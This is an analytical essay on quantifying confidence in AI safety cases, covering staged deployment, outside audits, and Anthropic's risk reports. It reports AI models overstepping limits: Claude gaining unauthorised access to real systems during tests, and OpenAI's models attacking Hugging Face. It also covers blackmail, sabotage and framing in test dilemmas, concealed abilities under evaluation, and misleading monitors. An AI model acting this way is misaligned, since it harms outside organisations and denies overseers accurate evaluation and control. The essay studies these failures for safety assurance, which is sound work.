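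The panel first answered 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. It was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning that its probabilities more closely matched how often events happened. The panel then estimated how likely each of eight defeaters from the cyber template was to hold. It gave seven of them between 62% and 73%, including doubts about whether serious attacks stay secret and whether commercial pressure biases the choice of test tasks. It gave 19% to the eighth, that a model schemes and resists the training meant to bring out its abilities.

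Repeating the procedure ten times changed the answers by only a few points. But fifty copies of one model share the same training and probably the same blind spots, so their agreement is weak evidence that the answers are right. The similarity of the seven answers also looks suspicious, because the defeaters concern different matters, and a model that had little information about any of them might well give "about two-thirds" each time. Barrett and colleagues suggest mixing human experts with the models. They also expect developers to resolve most of these defeaters with further work, and Assurance 2.0 would require them to do so before calculating any confidence.

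The estimates are more useful for deciding what to investigate first. In the seven-day example, one defeater is that novel attacks have gone unnoticed for weeks. Showing that this does not apply would raise confidence in the claim from 17% to 25%. Showing that the developer would follow its shutdown procedure under pressure would raise it only to 20%. Even if the absolute figures are far off, the safety team can conclude that better monitoring would help more, as long as the relative sizes of the estimates are roughly right.

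### Two lines of support

Confidence falls quickly in the seven-day example because the claim needs every component. It can rise if a developer has two separate reasons to believe the same claim. Littlewood and Wright, in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, compare such a two-legged argument to a system with a backup. Two different arguments might justify more confidence than either does alone, just as two different versions of a program might be more reliable together.

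If the two legs are independent, the claim is in doubt only where both fail, so assessors multiply the doubts. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers want to show that a program contains no unreachable code. Testing makes them 95% confident, and static analysis, which examines code without running it, makes them 90% confident. Multiplying the doubts of 5% and 10% gives 0.5%, which leaves 99.5% confidence.

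A second piece of evidence helps most when it would be surprising if the claim were false. After a thousand successful tests, another success is unsurprising and adds little. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a developer could look for novel cyberattacks in criminals' online chat groups and in reports shared by corporate security teams. If each source independently justified 60% confidence in detection, the two together would justify 84%. But confidence in the seven-day claim would rise only from 17% to 24%, because the other components would be as weak as before.

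Two legs are rarely independent. Littlewood and Wright studied the combination of testing with mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. They used a Bayesian belief network, a model of which judgements depend on which others. A similar network in Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report shows how one mistake can affect both legs. Engineers write the program from a specification and use the same specification to decide whether each test result is correct. If the specification is wrong, a faulty program may pass its tests, and the proof would not reveal the mistake either.

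Safety cases for AI have a similar weakness. Suppose a developer is 95% confident from automated tests that its model cannot help with serious attacks, and 90% confident from sessions with human experts. Suppose also that four percentage points of the doubt in each leg come from the possibility that the model recognises both as tests and hides its ability. The combined doubt cannot fall below 4%, however good the rest of the evidence is. The two legs together give about 95.9% confidence, instead of the 99.5% they would give if their doubts were independent, so the expert sessions have added less than one point. A developer would gain more from a second leg that did not rely on the model's honesty, such as evidence that its training never included the relevant skills.

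If nobody knows how far two legs overlap, assessors can calculate the extremes. Two legs at 49% each give 74% if they are independent, 49% if the doubts about them coincide completely, and 98% if each covers what the other leaves out. Bloomfield and Rushby also multiply the result by confidence in the side-claim that the legs are diverse. With 90% confidence in that side-claim, the result in the example about unreachable code drops from 99.5% to about 89.5%. This seems too low, because testing alone gave 95%, and learning that the second leg adds nothing should not weaken the first. A fairer calculation would use 95% for the 10% chance that the legs are not diverse, which gives about 99% overall.

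### Objections to the numbers

The best-known criticism of such calculations is *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), by the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway. A journal version followed in 2017. They examined twelve methods, reproducing the inventors' examples where they could and then changing the inputs. For nine of the methods, they found a case in which the answer made no sense.

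One problem is that good evidence can hide bad evidence. In an example with 21 hazards, Graydon and Holloway made the evidence about one hazard almost worthless. The score for overall safety fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, and the method still accepted the argument. When they then combined 19 of the well-supported hazards into one, the score fell to 0.08, although the system and what people knew about it had not changed. With another method, they cut confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 85% to 0.1%. Confidence that the system was safe fell only from 89% to 86%, although someone who does not trust the list has little reason to think that engineers have dealt with every hazard.

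Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 would have prevented most of these calculations, because a reviewer who thinks a hazard list is almost certainly incomplete would reject the argument as unsound. The two also multiply by confidence in the side-claim that the list is complete, so 85% confidence in that claim would give 76.5% confidence in safety, and 99.9% would give 89.9%. Weighting each hazard by its share of the total concern also deals with the merged hazards, since a merged hazard should carry the combined weight of its parts.

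The reply answers the extreme examples but still relies heavily on human judgement. A reviewer will spot a sub-claim with a 0.1% chance of being true, but might accept one with a 60% chance. The weights help only if someone knows roughly how the total risk divides among the hazards, and AI developers have no record of catastrophic misuse to estimate this from.

Graydon and Holloway's broader complaint is that nobody has shown that the numbers are accurate. Only two of the twelve methods came with any empirical evidence: an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts. Graydon and Holloway suggest some tests that a good method should pass:

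- Different people who apply it to the same argument should get similar results.
- Different but acceptable arguments about the same system should score about the same.
- Systems with higher scores should have fewer accidents.

They add that a method that always answered "medium" would pass the first test. So far, the language-model panel has shown little more than that kind of consistency, and there is no accident record to check the cyber template against.

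Engineers seem to agree with the critics. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases. Thirteen had negative views of quantitative methods, and only one had a positive view. Some doubted that a single number could capture the detail in a piece of evidence.

More realistic methods also require more guesses. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (2026) describes one that uses a Bayesian belief network. The user gives a probability for each piece of evidence and chooses, for each step, whether the claim needs all of its supports or only one. The user then estimates how much each support matters and how much doubt would remain even if all of them held. For the seven-day example this comes to 21 numbers, compared with seven under the product rule. The extra numbers can represent dependencies that the simpler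 rules ignore, but experts have to supply them and may know even less about them than about the evidence.

These objections are strong arguments against treating a figure such as 95% as a pass mark. They are weaker arguments against using estimates to find the weak parts of a safety case, because assessors who must put a number on every component at least have to look at each one. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an "illusion of rigor". It recommends that developers record the reasons and assumptions behind each defeater and its possible impact, particularly when they dismiss one. A reviewer can check those reasons even if the final number means little.

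### Grades in place of numbers

Using words such as "moderate" or "high" could help a developer avoid false precision, but people interpret such words differently. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the Bay of Pigs invasion, where officials disagreed about what a "fair chance" of success meant, which contributed to the failure. They also give an example of misplaced trust in numbers. Before the Challenger disaster, NASA's managers relied on risk estimates that understated the uncertainty, although engineers had serious concerns about the seals.

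Verbal confidence ratings are also hard to combine. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a scale on which "confident" stands for 90% and "very confident" for 99%. If a claim needs seven independent components and an assessor is "confident" in each, the probability that all seven hold is 48%. A common shortcut gives the whole argument the grade of its weakest part, which here would be "confident", although the claim is slightly more likely to be false than true. With seven "very confident" components, the probability would be 93%.

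*Certus* (Diemert and Weber, 2025) proposes a compromise. Its software lets assessors describe confidence in ordinary words, each standing for a fuzzy set, which is a range of values with blurred edges. "High" might fit 90% completely and 75% only partly. The assessors also write down the rules for combining these judgements, so a reviewer can inspect them. Assessors don't have to pretend to know that confidence is 83% rather than 80%, but they still have to choose the right words and rules. The approach has been demonstrated on a single example from the car industry.

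Grades can also describe the work behind a judgement. Regulators of aircraft and industrial software already use levels of this kind. For AI, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and co-authors, proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for outside audits of the leading developers. The lower three are as follows.

| Level | Length | What the auditors can examine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Typically a few weeks | One AI system, through the same kind of interface that customers' software uses, with several versions and settings and a little non-public information |
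| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | One or more systems and the company's practices, with partial access to the models' internals, unredacted safety cases, samples of training logs, staff interviews and some continuous monitoring |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Full access to the models' internals, more extensive monitoring and authority to look into any area of concern |

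These grades are easier to check than a probability, because an outsider can find out whether the auditors interviewed staff or saw the unredacted safety case. They also address the problem that a developer's confidence may depend on evidence nobody else has seen, which no calculation can fix. At AAL-2, auditors can remove all of a model's safeguards before testing it, whereas someone who tests only the public version may mistake a good filter for a lack of ability.

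The levels describe how confident the auditors are in their conclusion, favorable or not. Auditors could spend three years inside a company and conclude with high assurance that its model is dangerous, while a brief AAL-1 audit could find no problems with a model that is safe. The levels also don't correspond to probabilities, so a regulator can't tell from "high assurance" whether the remaining chance of error is 10% or 0.1%. If a company advertised a "high assurance" audit without publishing the findings, its customers would know how thorough the audit was but not how risky the model is.

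## The view that weaker evidence can justify narrower deployment

A developer who cannot tell whether the remaining chance of error is 10% or 0.1% may still know enough to let a few people use a model. The expected harm from a deployment is roughly the number of uses, times the chance that a use goes wrong, times the harm when one does. Cutting a billion uses to a thousand cuts the expected harm a millionfold, so evidence far too weak for the large release may be enough for the small one. The small release also produces evidence for the next decision, because if a thousand uses go well, the developer has better grounds for allowing ten thousand. Doctors raise the dose of a new drug in steps for similar reasons, and AI companies have released some models in stages.

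*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) applies this reasoning to aircraft. A type of airliner may make between 100 million and a billion flights over its life, but test pilots might complete only about a thousand before certification. A thousand flights cannot show that the software will work for a billion. But at first the regulator needs confidence only about the next six months, when few of the aircraft will be flying. If those months pass without a failure, that record helps to justify flying a larger fleet for the following six.

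### What a clean record shows

Suppose that a model fails on a fraction *p* of its uses and that the uses are independent of one another. The chance of *n* uses without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The rule that *n* clean tests limit the failure rate to about 3/n, with 95% confidence, comes from setting this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. At any higher failure rate, a clean record would happen less than 5% of the time.

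After 3,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%. At that rate, a developer should expect one failure in 1,000 uses and 10,000 failures in ten million. If one failure would be tolerable and 10,000 would not, the same test results justify a release limited to 1,000 uses but not one with ten million.

The developer may also want to know how likely the next stage is to go well. That requires a prior, a judgement made before the trials about which failure rates are likely. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The chance that the next *m* uses are clean is the average chance of n + m clean uses, divided by the average chance of the *n* already seen:

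∫(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ dp ÷ ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. After 3,000 clean trials, the chance of a clean run is about 91% for the next 300 uses, 75% for the next 1,000 and 50% for the next 3,000. It falls to 0.03% for the next ten million.

A developer who wanted a 90% chance of getting through each stage without a failure could increase the total number of uses by about one-ninth at each stage. Getting from 3,000 to ten million would take 77 stages. The chance of no failures in any of them is 0.03%, the same as if the developer had released the model for all ten million uses at once, because the probabilities for the stages multiply. Staging a release does not make a first failure less likely, but it limits how many follow. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, an immediate release to ten million uses would cause about 10,000 failures. A developer who checked the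 record after each small stage, and stopped after finding a failure, would probably see one or two. Staging has this benefit only if the developer can detect the failure and withdraw the model.

### Starting from a less arbitrary prior

A uniform prior on the failure rate is hard to defend. Before any trials, it allows only a 0.1% chance that the rate is below 0.1%, which seems too pessimistic for a carefully engineered product, and nobody has a particular reason to believe it. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) ask the assessor for only one number, the probability that the system has no dangerous design faults and so will never cause a mishap. Their main example is self-driving vehicles.

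The assessor doesn't have to say how the remaining probability is spread over other failure rates, because Bishop and colleagues calculate the result for the least favourable spread. That spread puts all the remaining probability on a single failure rate, low enough for the system to have survived its trials but high enough to produce failures in the next stage. Whatever the real spread is, confidence in a failure-free next stage will be at least as high as the calculated figure.

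The result depends only on the assessor's initial probability that the system is faultless and on how large the next stage is compared with the clean use so far. The table gives the initial probability needed to reach three levels of confidence.

| Size of the next stage | For 90% confidence that it is clean | For 95% | For 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-fifth of past use | 26% | 50% | 86% |
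| Equal to past use | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| Five times past use | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| A hundred times past use | 89% | 95% | 99% |

After 3,000 uses without a failure, an assessor who started out 82% sure that the system was faultless could be 95% confident that the next 3,000 would also be free of failures. To be as confident about the next 300,000, the assessor would need to have started out about 95% sure, so the first 3,000 uses would have added almost nothing. A clean record can therefore support a modest expansion, but a hundredfold expansion has to rest on what the developer knew beforehand.

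Bishop and colleagues describe how a company might begin road tests. An assessor is 80% confident that the accident rate is no higher than one in 100 million kilometres, and wants to be 90% confident that the tests will finish without an accident. They calculate that these conditions allow three times as much driving as the company has already completed. One car runs for a month, then three cars run for a month, then nine. If nothing goes wrong, those 13 vehicle-months support another 39, enough for the nine cars to run for a little over four months.

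Because the method measures confidence in amounts of use, a growing deployment uses up the amount its record supports sooner. If the record supports five times as much future use as past use, a fleet of constant size could run for five times as long as it already has, but a fleet that grows by the same number of vehicles each month could run for only about one and a half times as long. A chat service whose use doubled every month could run for about two and a half months, and that period would never lengthen, however long the service had run without a failure. A regulator who approved the service for a year based on its past record would allow far more use than that record supports.

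The assessor's probability that the system is faultless is the difficult input. Bishop and colleagues think a meaningful chance of faultlessness is plausible only for very simple systems, such as a monitor that brakes when an obstacle is too close. For a complex system, the assessor can instead state a probability that the failure rate is below some very small figure. This works much like faultlessness if the next stage of deployment is short enough that a failure at that rate would be unlikely. But the assessor can then never predict a failure rate below that figure unless other evidence justifies a lower one. Someone who starts with one in a thousand would still have to predict one in a thousand after a billion uses without failure.

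Nobody has good grounds for thinking that a large language model is faultless. In an AI safety case, the assessor's estimate of the chance that something has no faults probably applies better to a simple safeguard around the model, such as the physical absence of any network connection. An engineer can inspect such a safeguard and form a reasonable view of whether it has any faults.

In the method's basic form, a single mishap also destroys all confidence in future operation. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on. If a company aims for fewer than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres and has one in the first 100,000, it should be alarmed. Later, even an acceptably safe fleet will have accidents, so the method needs extending to handle them. A developer of a language model would need that extension much sooner, unless it counted only very serious failures as mishaps.

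### Why testing alone falls short

The method relies so heavily on prior judgement because testing alone can rarely establish very low failure rates, as two papers argued in 1993. Regulators wanted the chance of a catastrophic failure in some aircraft systems to be below one in a billion per hour. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for a similar target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing. Engineers testing ten copies at once would wait about 114,000 years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years, and one failure would give only a rough estimate of the rate.

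Fixing the faults that tests reveal does not avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli took data on six programs whose failure rates had dropped as programmers removed bugs, and assumed the improvement would continue at the same pace. For one program, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with Bayesian reasoning. For an observer with no useful prior knowledge, a system that has run for a time t₀ without failing has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running for a further time t without failing. This is nearly the same formula as for the uniform prior, and it gives even odds that the system will run for another t₀. An observer who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure must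 first see a billion hours without failure, or start with a strong belief that the system is that reliable.

They also considered whether a developer could base such a belief on its track record. If an organisation has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known about its methods, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this formula, a developer that had released eight models without serious harm would have a 90% chance of doing the same with the ninth. This estimate is probably too high, because the formula assumes that the new model is like the old ones, and developers release new models largely because those models can do more.

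Large-scale testing looks more feasible for language models, because a developer can run many copies at once and a short conversation takes seconds. Millions of such trials are affordable, although repeating a task that takes the model hours would be far more expensive. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that faster computers had already made very extensive simulated testing feasible for ordinary software. Other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test set-up is realistic and whether the results are judged reliably. Littlewood and Strigini denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what engineers can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence. They also mentioned that requirements could be less stringent early in a system's life, which they saw as a social and political decision about acceptable risk.

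A small amount of careful use can be informative if the main worry is a large hidden fault. Strigini (2025) gives the example of a developer who is 90% sure that the chance of a mishap is one in ten million per mission, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is one in a hundred. The overall risk is about one in a thousand per mission. A system with the higher failure rate would have only a 5% chance of completing 300 missions without a mishap. After 300 such missions, the developer could lower the probability of the higher rate from 10% to about half a per cent, and the overall risk to about one in 18,000. But if the worry were a fault that appears once in 100,000 missions, the developer would learn almost nothing from 300 missions without a mishap.

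### Whether the sums apply to language models

All these calculations depend on conditions that hold reasonably well for a machine doing a fixed job in a factory:

- The trials resemble later use.
- Separate trials provide separate evidence, because a failure in one doesn't make a failure in another more likely.
- The model stays the same.
- Someone notices every failure.
- There is a limit to the harm that one failure can do.

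In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. To pass a group, a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, or give 16 correct answers in all. The five models passed 86% of the groups on average, which shows that a failure rate that looks small for one use can matter a great deal over repeated use.

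Those scores probably overstate how often the models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a trial panel had got wrong. Safety tests can also understate failure rates, particularly if a developer has trained the model on similar cases.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this in older Claude models. Their main tests placed a model in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goals by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases. The researchers then trained it on thousands of similar dilemmas, with answers in which the assistant declined and explained its ethical reasons. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more data. But the training did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits, which covered a wider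 range of situations. For the trained model, the 3/n rule would have given a reassuring limit on the rate of misconduct, but the limit would have held only for dilemmas like those in its training.

Training on conversations in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas produced the same improvement on the original test with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and the model also did better in the audits. Because this training looked very different from the test, the good score was better evidence about behaviour elsewhere. However, Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their audits cannot rule out situations in which a model would take harmful action. A safety case that relies on clean trials should state what the developer trained the model on, because a score on cases similar to the training data deserves much less weight.

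Staged deployment makes it harder to get representative evidence. A cautious developer starts with people it trusts, who are less likely than the public to attempt a cyberattack or search for ways around the safeguards. If a hundred security firms used the model for a year without misusing it, that would be weak evidence of what anonymous users would do. Bishop and colleagues make a similar point about cars, whose record in summer is a poor guide to winter. The developer could instead open the model to a random 1% of the public, which would give much better evidence about the other 99%, but that 1% would include some people who want to do harm.

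Repeated trials may also provide less evidence than their number suggests. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries. If the tries were independent, it would have answered about 91% of questions correctly four times in a row, but it did so for 97.5%, because it almost always got a question right every time or wrong every time. A developer who ran 500 such questions six times each would have 3,000 results but about 500 independent pieces of evidence, so the 3/n limit would be 0.6% instead of 0.1%. Weaker models were less consistent, so the researchers learned more from repeating questions with them.

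Rewording a question was more useful than repeating it. Among the twelve best models, failing one question only weakly predicted failure on its close variants. But different models often failed on the same wording. In one group of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, while the other three variants caused few problems. An earlier model, or a second model used as a check, may therefore have the same blind spots as the model being deployed. Failures can also come in bursts in real use, because people share prompts that get around a model's safeguards. A small deployment could easily end before anyone finds such a prompt, and a large one could then have thousands of failures from the same weakness.

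A record of clean use also applies only to the version that produced it, and companies update their models often. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 50% of the question groups, while Fable 5.2 passed 74%. Even within one version, GPT-6.2 Astra passed 92% of the groups at its highest reasoning effort but 74% at low effort, so evidence gathered at one setting would mislead a developer who sold the model at another. Google withdrew one of its models during the study and redirected requests for it to a successor, so a customer can start using a different model without choosing to.

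A developer who can show that a change has not made a system worse can reuse some of the earlier evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving vehicle that moves to an area with fewer dangerous situations. After 200 clean runs in the new area, the calculated confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean runs from the old area raises it only to about 89.9%, and more runs from the old area add very little. A developer who retrained a language model would often have less reason to assume an improvement, since training that fixes one behaviour can affect others.

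Undetected failures weaken the evidence. If monitoring catches a fraction *d* of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 3/(d × n). For example, if monitoring catches one failure in ten, 3,000 apparently clean uses are consistent with a failure rate of up to 1%, rather than 0.1%. Answers were easier to judge in the study by Kelly and colleagues because the questions had short, definite answers. They used a language model as the judge, and a second model that reviewed the answers marked wrong flagged about 3% of them as possibly correct. A safety case needs the opposite check, for harmful outputs that the judge marked harmless. Even a good judge would miss some harm. A person might collect innocent-looking answers over several weeks and misuse them months later, after the developer has counted each conversation as clean and widened access.

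The exposure argument also depends on how bad a single failure can be. Many of the mistakes in *Humanity's First Exam* were small, such as a count off by one. If no failure can cost more than £10,000, a thousand uses with a failure rate of 0.1% have an expected cost of at most £10,000, and a company could insure against it. If one failure could help someone start a pandemic, the same failure rate is too high even for a thousand uses. Cutting the number of uses to a hundred would still leave almost a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

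For harm on that scale, restricting what the model can do is more useful than restricting how many people use it. A model that cannot reach the internet, spend money or change important files can do only limited damage, however many users it has. The limits also have to hold when the model itself tries to get around them, which they did not when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Before starting even a small deployment of a model that might cause a catastrophe, a developer would need an inability or control argument strong enough to rule that out in the chosen setting. Early use could then provide evidence about lesser failures, which are tolerable enough for the developer to learn from.

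## The view that developers should publish risk estimates instead

Ryan Greenblatt expects companies to deploy potentially catastrophic models without a safety case, and in January 2025 he urged safety researchers to plan for this. He would rather developers look for evidence of danger and report the risk as they see it than work on safety cases they probably can't complete.

### Why Greenblatt expects safety cases to fail

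Greenblatt defines a high-assurance safety case as a structured, auditable argument that an AI system is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe given how the company will deploy it. He suggests limiting the chance of catastrophe to 0.25% over the company's whole lifetime, though he has some sympathy for 1%. Ideally, a limit of about that size would cover all AI companies combined, because otherwise each new company would add to the total risk. His argument concerns AI that beats top human experts at virtually every task someone can do remotely. If companies build it within four years, he thinks they have less than a 20% chance of producing such safety cases.

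One obstacle is that a company would have to protect its model weights from the most capable governments, even if stealing them were a top priority for those governments. Greenblatt thinks no company is likely to manage this within four years, particularly without crippling its own productivity.

Greenblatt sees about a 15% chance that the model's architecture, its behaviour and experiments on deliberately misaligned models would all give reassuring results about scheming. Even then, he would see roughly a 3% chance that the model was scheming. Reducing that to 0.25% would require further evidence that cut the risk about twelvefold. A control argument that cut it tenfold would leave 0.3%, and he sees perhaps a 40% chance that even this is infeasible at a price a competitive company could pay. These are rough personal guesses, and Greenblatt expects any estimate of scheming to depend heavily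 on the estimator's prior beliefs.

Earlier AI models could speed up the safety research. Greenblatt thinks they might add the equivalent of six years of work under optimistic assumptions. But five of those years would come from models powerful enough to need their own safety cases.

He doesn't expect companies to wait until the research is done, because a pause of many years would ruin a company whose rivals carried on. In many circumstances he would not want even an unusually responsible company to pause alone, since it could use its models to reduce the risk from other companies' models. He doubts that companies would stop if they thought they were imposing a 5% annual risk of existential catastrophe, though some might if the risk were above 50%. OpenAI's two-week pause in the summer of 2026 is the kind of short delay he thought companies would accept.

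### Arguing for safety and looking for danger

Greenblatt also thinks that writing a safety case is bad for researchers' judgement because they have to argue that a model is safe. They may design tests that would support the argument if the results were good but would change nobody's decision if the results were bad. He prefers tests that could produce clear evidence of danger or show which safety technique works best. Since informed people disagree so much about the size of the risk, he thinks evidence they can all examine is more useful than a document defending one conclusion.

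Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence of risk, and does so throughout development. On this view, Greenblatt is criticising a document that a company writes at the end to justify a launch. That seems right about the method, but it does not remove the developer's incentive to reach a favourable conclusion. Risk reports have the same problem, since their writers know that reporting a high risk would hurt their employer. Barrett and colleagues proposed having an outsider act as prosecutor, which would help with either document.

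Joshua Clymer, who led one of the first papers on AI safety cases, thinks risk reports are a better approach in the near term because safety cases take more work and would restrict development more. Clymer expects most of the value of safety cases to come from clearer thinking. For example, someone writing a safety case has to consider that an argument in an unusual conversation might turn one copy of a model hostile, and that this copy might then use the same argument to persuade the others.

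A developer who estimates a 5% chance of catastrophe could write a safety case claiming that the chance is no more than 5%, and Greenblatt thinks this would have much the same effect as an ordinary risk analysis. Safety cases and risk analyses differ more in what happens after someone reads the number than in the number itself.

### What Anthropic's policy requires

Anthropic has gone furthest in publishing risk estimates. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions by the company's models contributing to a catastrophe. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's released models, and any internal model that poses significantly more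 risk from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports.

The reports must address at least four threats: known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by misaligned models, and AI that automates research fast enough to threaten international security. For each threat, Anthropic presents evidence about what its models can do and how they behave, describes its safeguards, and assesses the remaining risk. It then assesses the overall risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. It must also disclose noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in its previous report.

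The policy assigns no probabilities to words such as "very low" and "low". Anthropic's own experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, normally receive the report after that decision. They have to approve it only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the marginal risk argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other companies' models.

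Outside review is required when the Trust asks for it. It is also required when the report covers a "highly capable" model (one that has passed the policy's threshold for automated AI research) and the public version omits so much that readers cannot judge the conclusion. Anthropic has sought reviews more often than the policy requires.

The policy does not require Anthropic to stop at any risk rating. It commits the company to delay in only two scenarios, both of which depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a clear lead and has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the relevant competitors can make such arguments, it will delay until its own precautions match theirs. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause. If it found that industry-wide risk was high and went ahead partly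 because rivals were doing the same, it would have to describe the competition, the benefits of continuing and its efforts to alert the public and governments.

Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones will set the pace. Its recommendations for the whole industry are much closer to safety cases. For sabotage, it wants every frontier developer to make a strong argument that its models will not make a later catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. It thinks third parties should probably decide whether such arguments are adequate, but it will not bind itself to that standard unconditionally.

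### The sabotage argument in the August 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is 186 pages long and covers the company's models as of 15 July. The most capable was an unreleased system called Model 2, which was slightly stronger overall than Claude Mythos 5. Staff used it heavily, for example to write software and generate training data, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The report's argument about sabotage consists of eight claims.

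| Claim | What it covers | Anthropic's conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Strong abilities to do harm without anyone noticing | Unlikely |
| 2 | Harm from misalignment that Anthropic already knows about | Low expected harm |
| 3 | Severe misalignment that affects the model everywhere and that nobody has found | Very unlikely |
| 4 | Severe, undiscovered misalignment that appears only in certain contexts | Low expected harm |
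| 5 | Whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
| 6 | Whether they would prevent one from undiscovered misalignment that affects the model everywhere | Somewhat likely |
| 7 | Whether Anthropic has considered the right threats | Sufficient |
| 8 | Misalignment that someone deliberately trained into the model | Low risk |

Claim 3 depends on four lines of evidence, none of which Anthropic considers conclusive. Experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones each suggest that hidden, pervasive misalignment is "unlikely". Experience with deliberately adversarial training processes and a study of how the company trained the current models each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely". Together, these lines can support "very unlikely" only if they are fairly independent. The earlier models are reassuring only if Anthropic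 would have noticed their misalignment, probably through tests similar to those it now uses on the current models. Anthropic lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of its argument, and this weakness could affect at least two of the four lines.

The safeguards in claim 5 include automated checks of the models' activity logs, human code review, sandboxes and classifiers that block certain actions. Checking logs afterwards helps if someone can undo the damage, but irreversible harm has to be prevented beforehand. Anthropic therefore assesses detection and prevention separately. It considers prevention only "somewhat likely" for outside customers, but thinks a catastrophe is less likely to start with them than inside the company. The weaker wording of claim 6 makes sense because a model that is misaligned everywhere may also mislead whatever monitors it.

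Without numbers, it is hard to tell how much risk these claims imply together. Suppose "very unlikely" in claim 3 means 2%, and "somewhat likely" in claim 6 means 60%. The chance that the model has pervasive hidden misalignment and the safeguards would fail is then 0.8%, over three times Greenblatt's limit. If the model also needs strong covert abilities, and "unlikely" in claim 1 means 20%, the chance falls to 0.16%, which is within the limit. Even then, Greenblatt's 0.25% limit is for the company's whole lifetime, and Anthropic's report covers only the models of one summer.

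Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. In the report, Anthropic raised its misalignment rating to "low" after the incidents, though it thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

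Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. The fourth case occurred in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, before Anthropic rated the risk "very low" in February. A developer can honestly publish a mistaken estimate if it doesn't know what its models have done.

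The report also corrected an earlier assessment of known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had previously missed, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). This supports Greenblatt's preference for regular reporting, since a company that has to revisit its old claims has a chance to admit such a gap. But for those eleven months, anyone who relied on the published safeguards overestimated them.

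### What outside reviewers accepted and disputed

METR has reviewed these reports since the pilot. In March 2026, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, although it found several of the supporting claims weak. METR relied partly on the model having been in use for weeks without a major incident. That is little evidence against rare failures, and even less against sabotage that nobody would notice. At the time of the review, the January break-in by an early version of the same model was still unknown, though it happened in a test and not in ordinary use.

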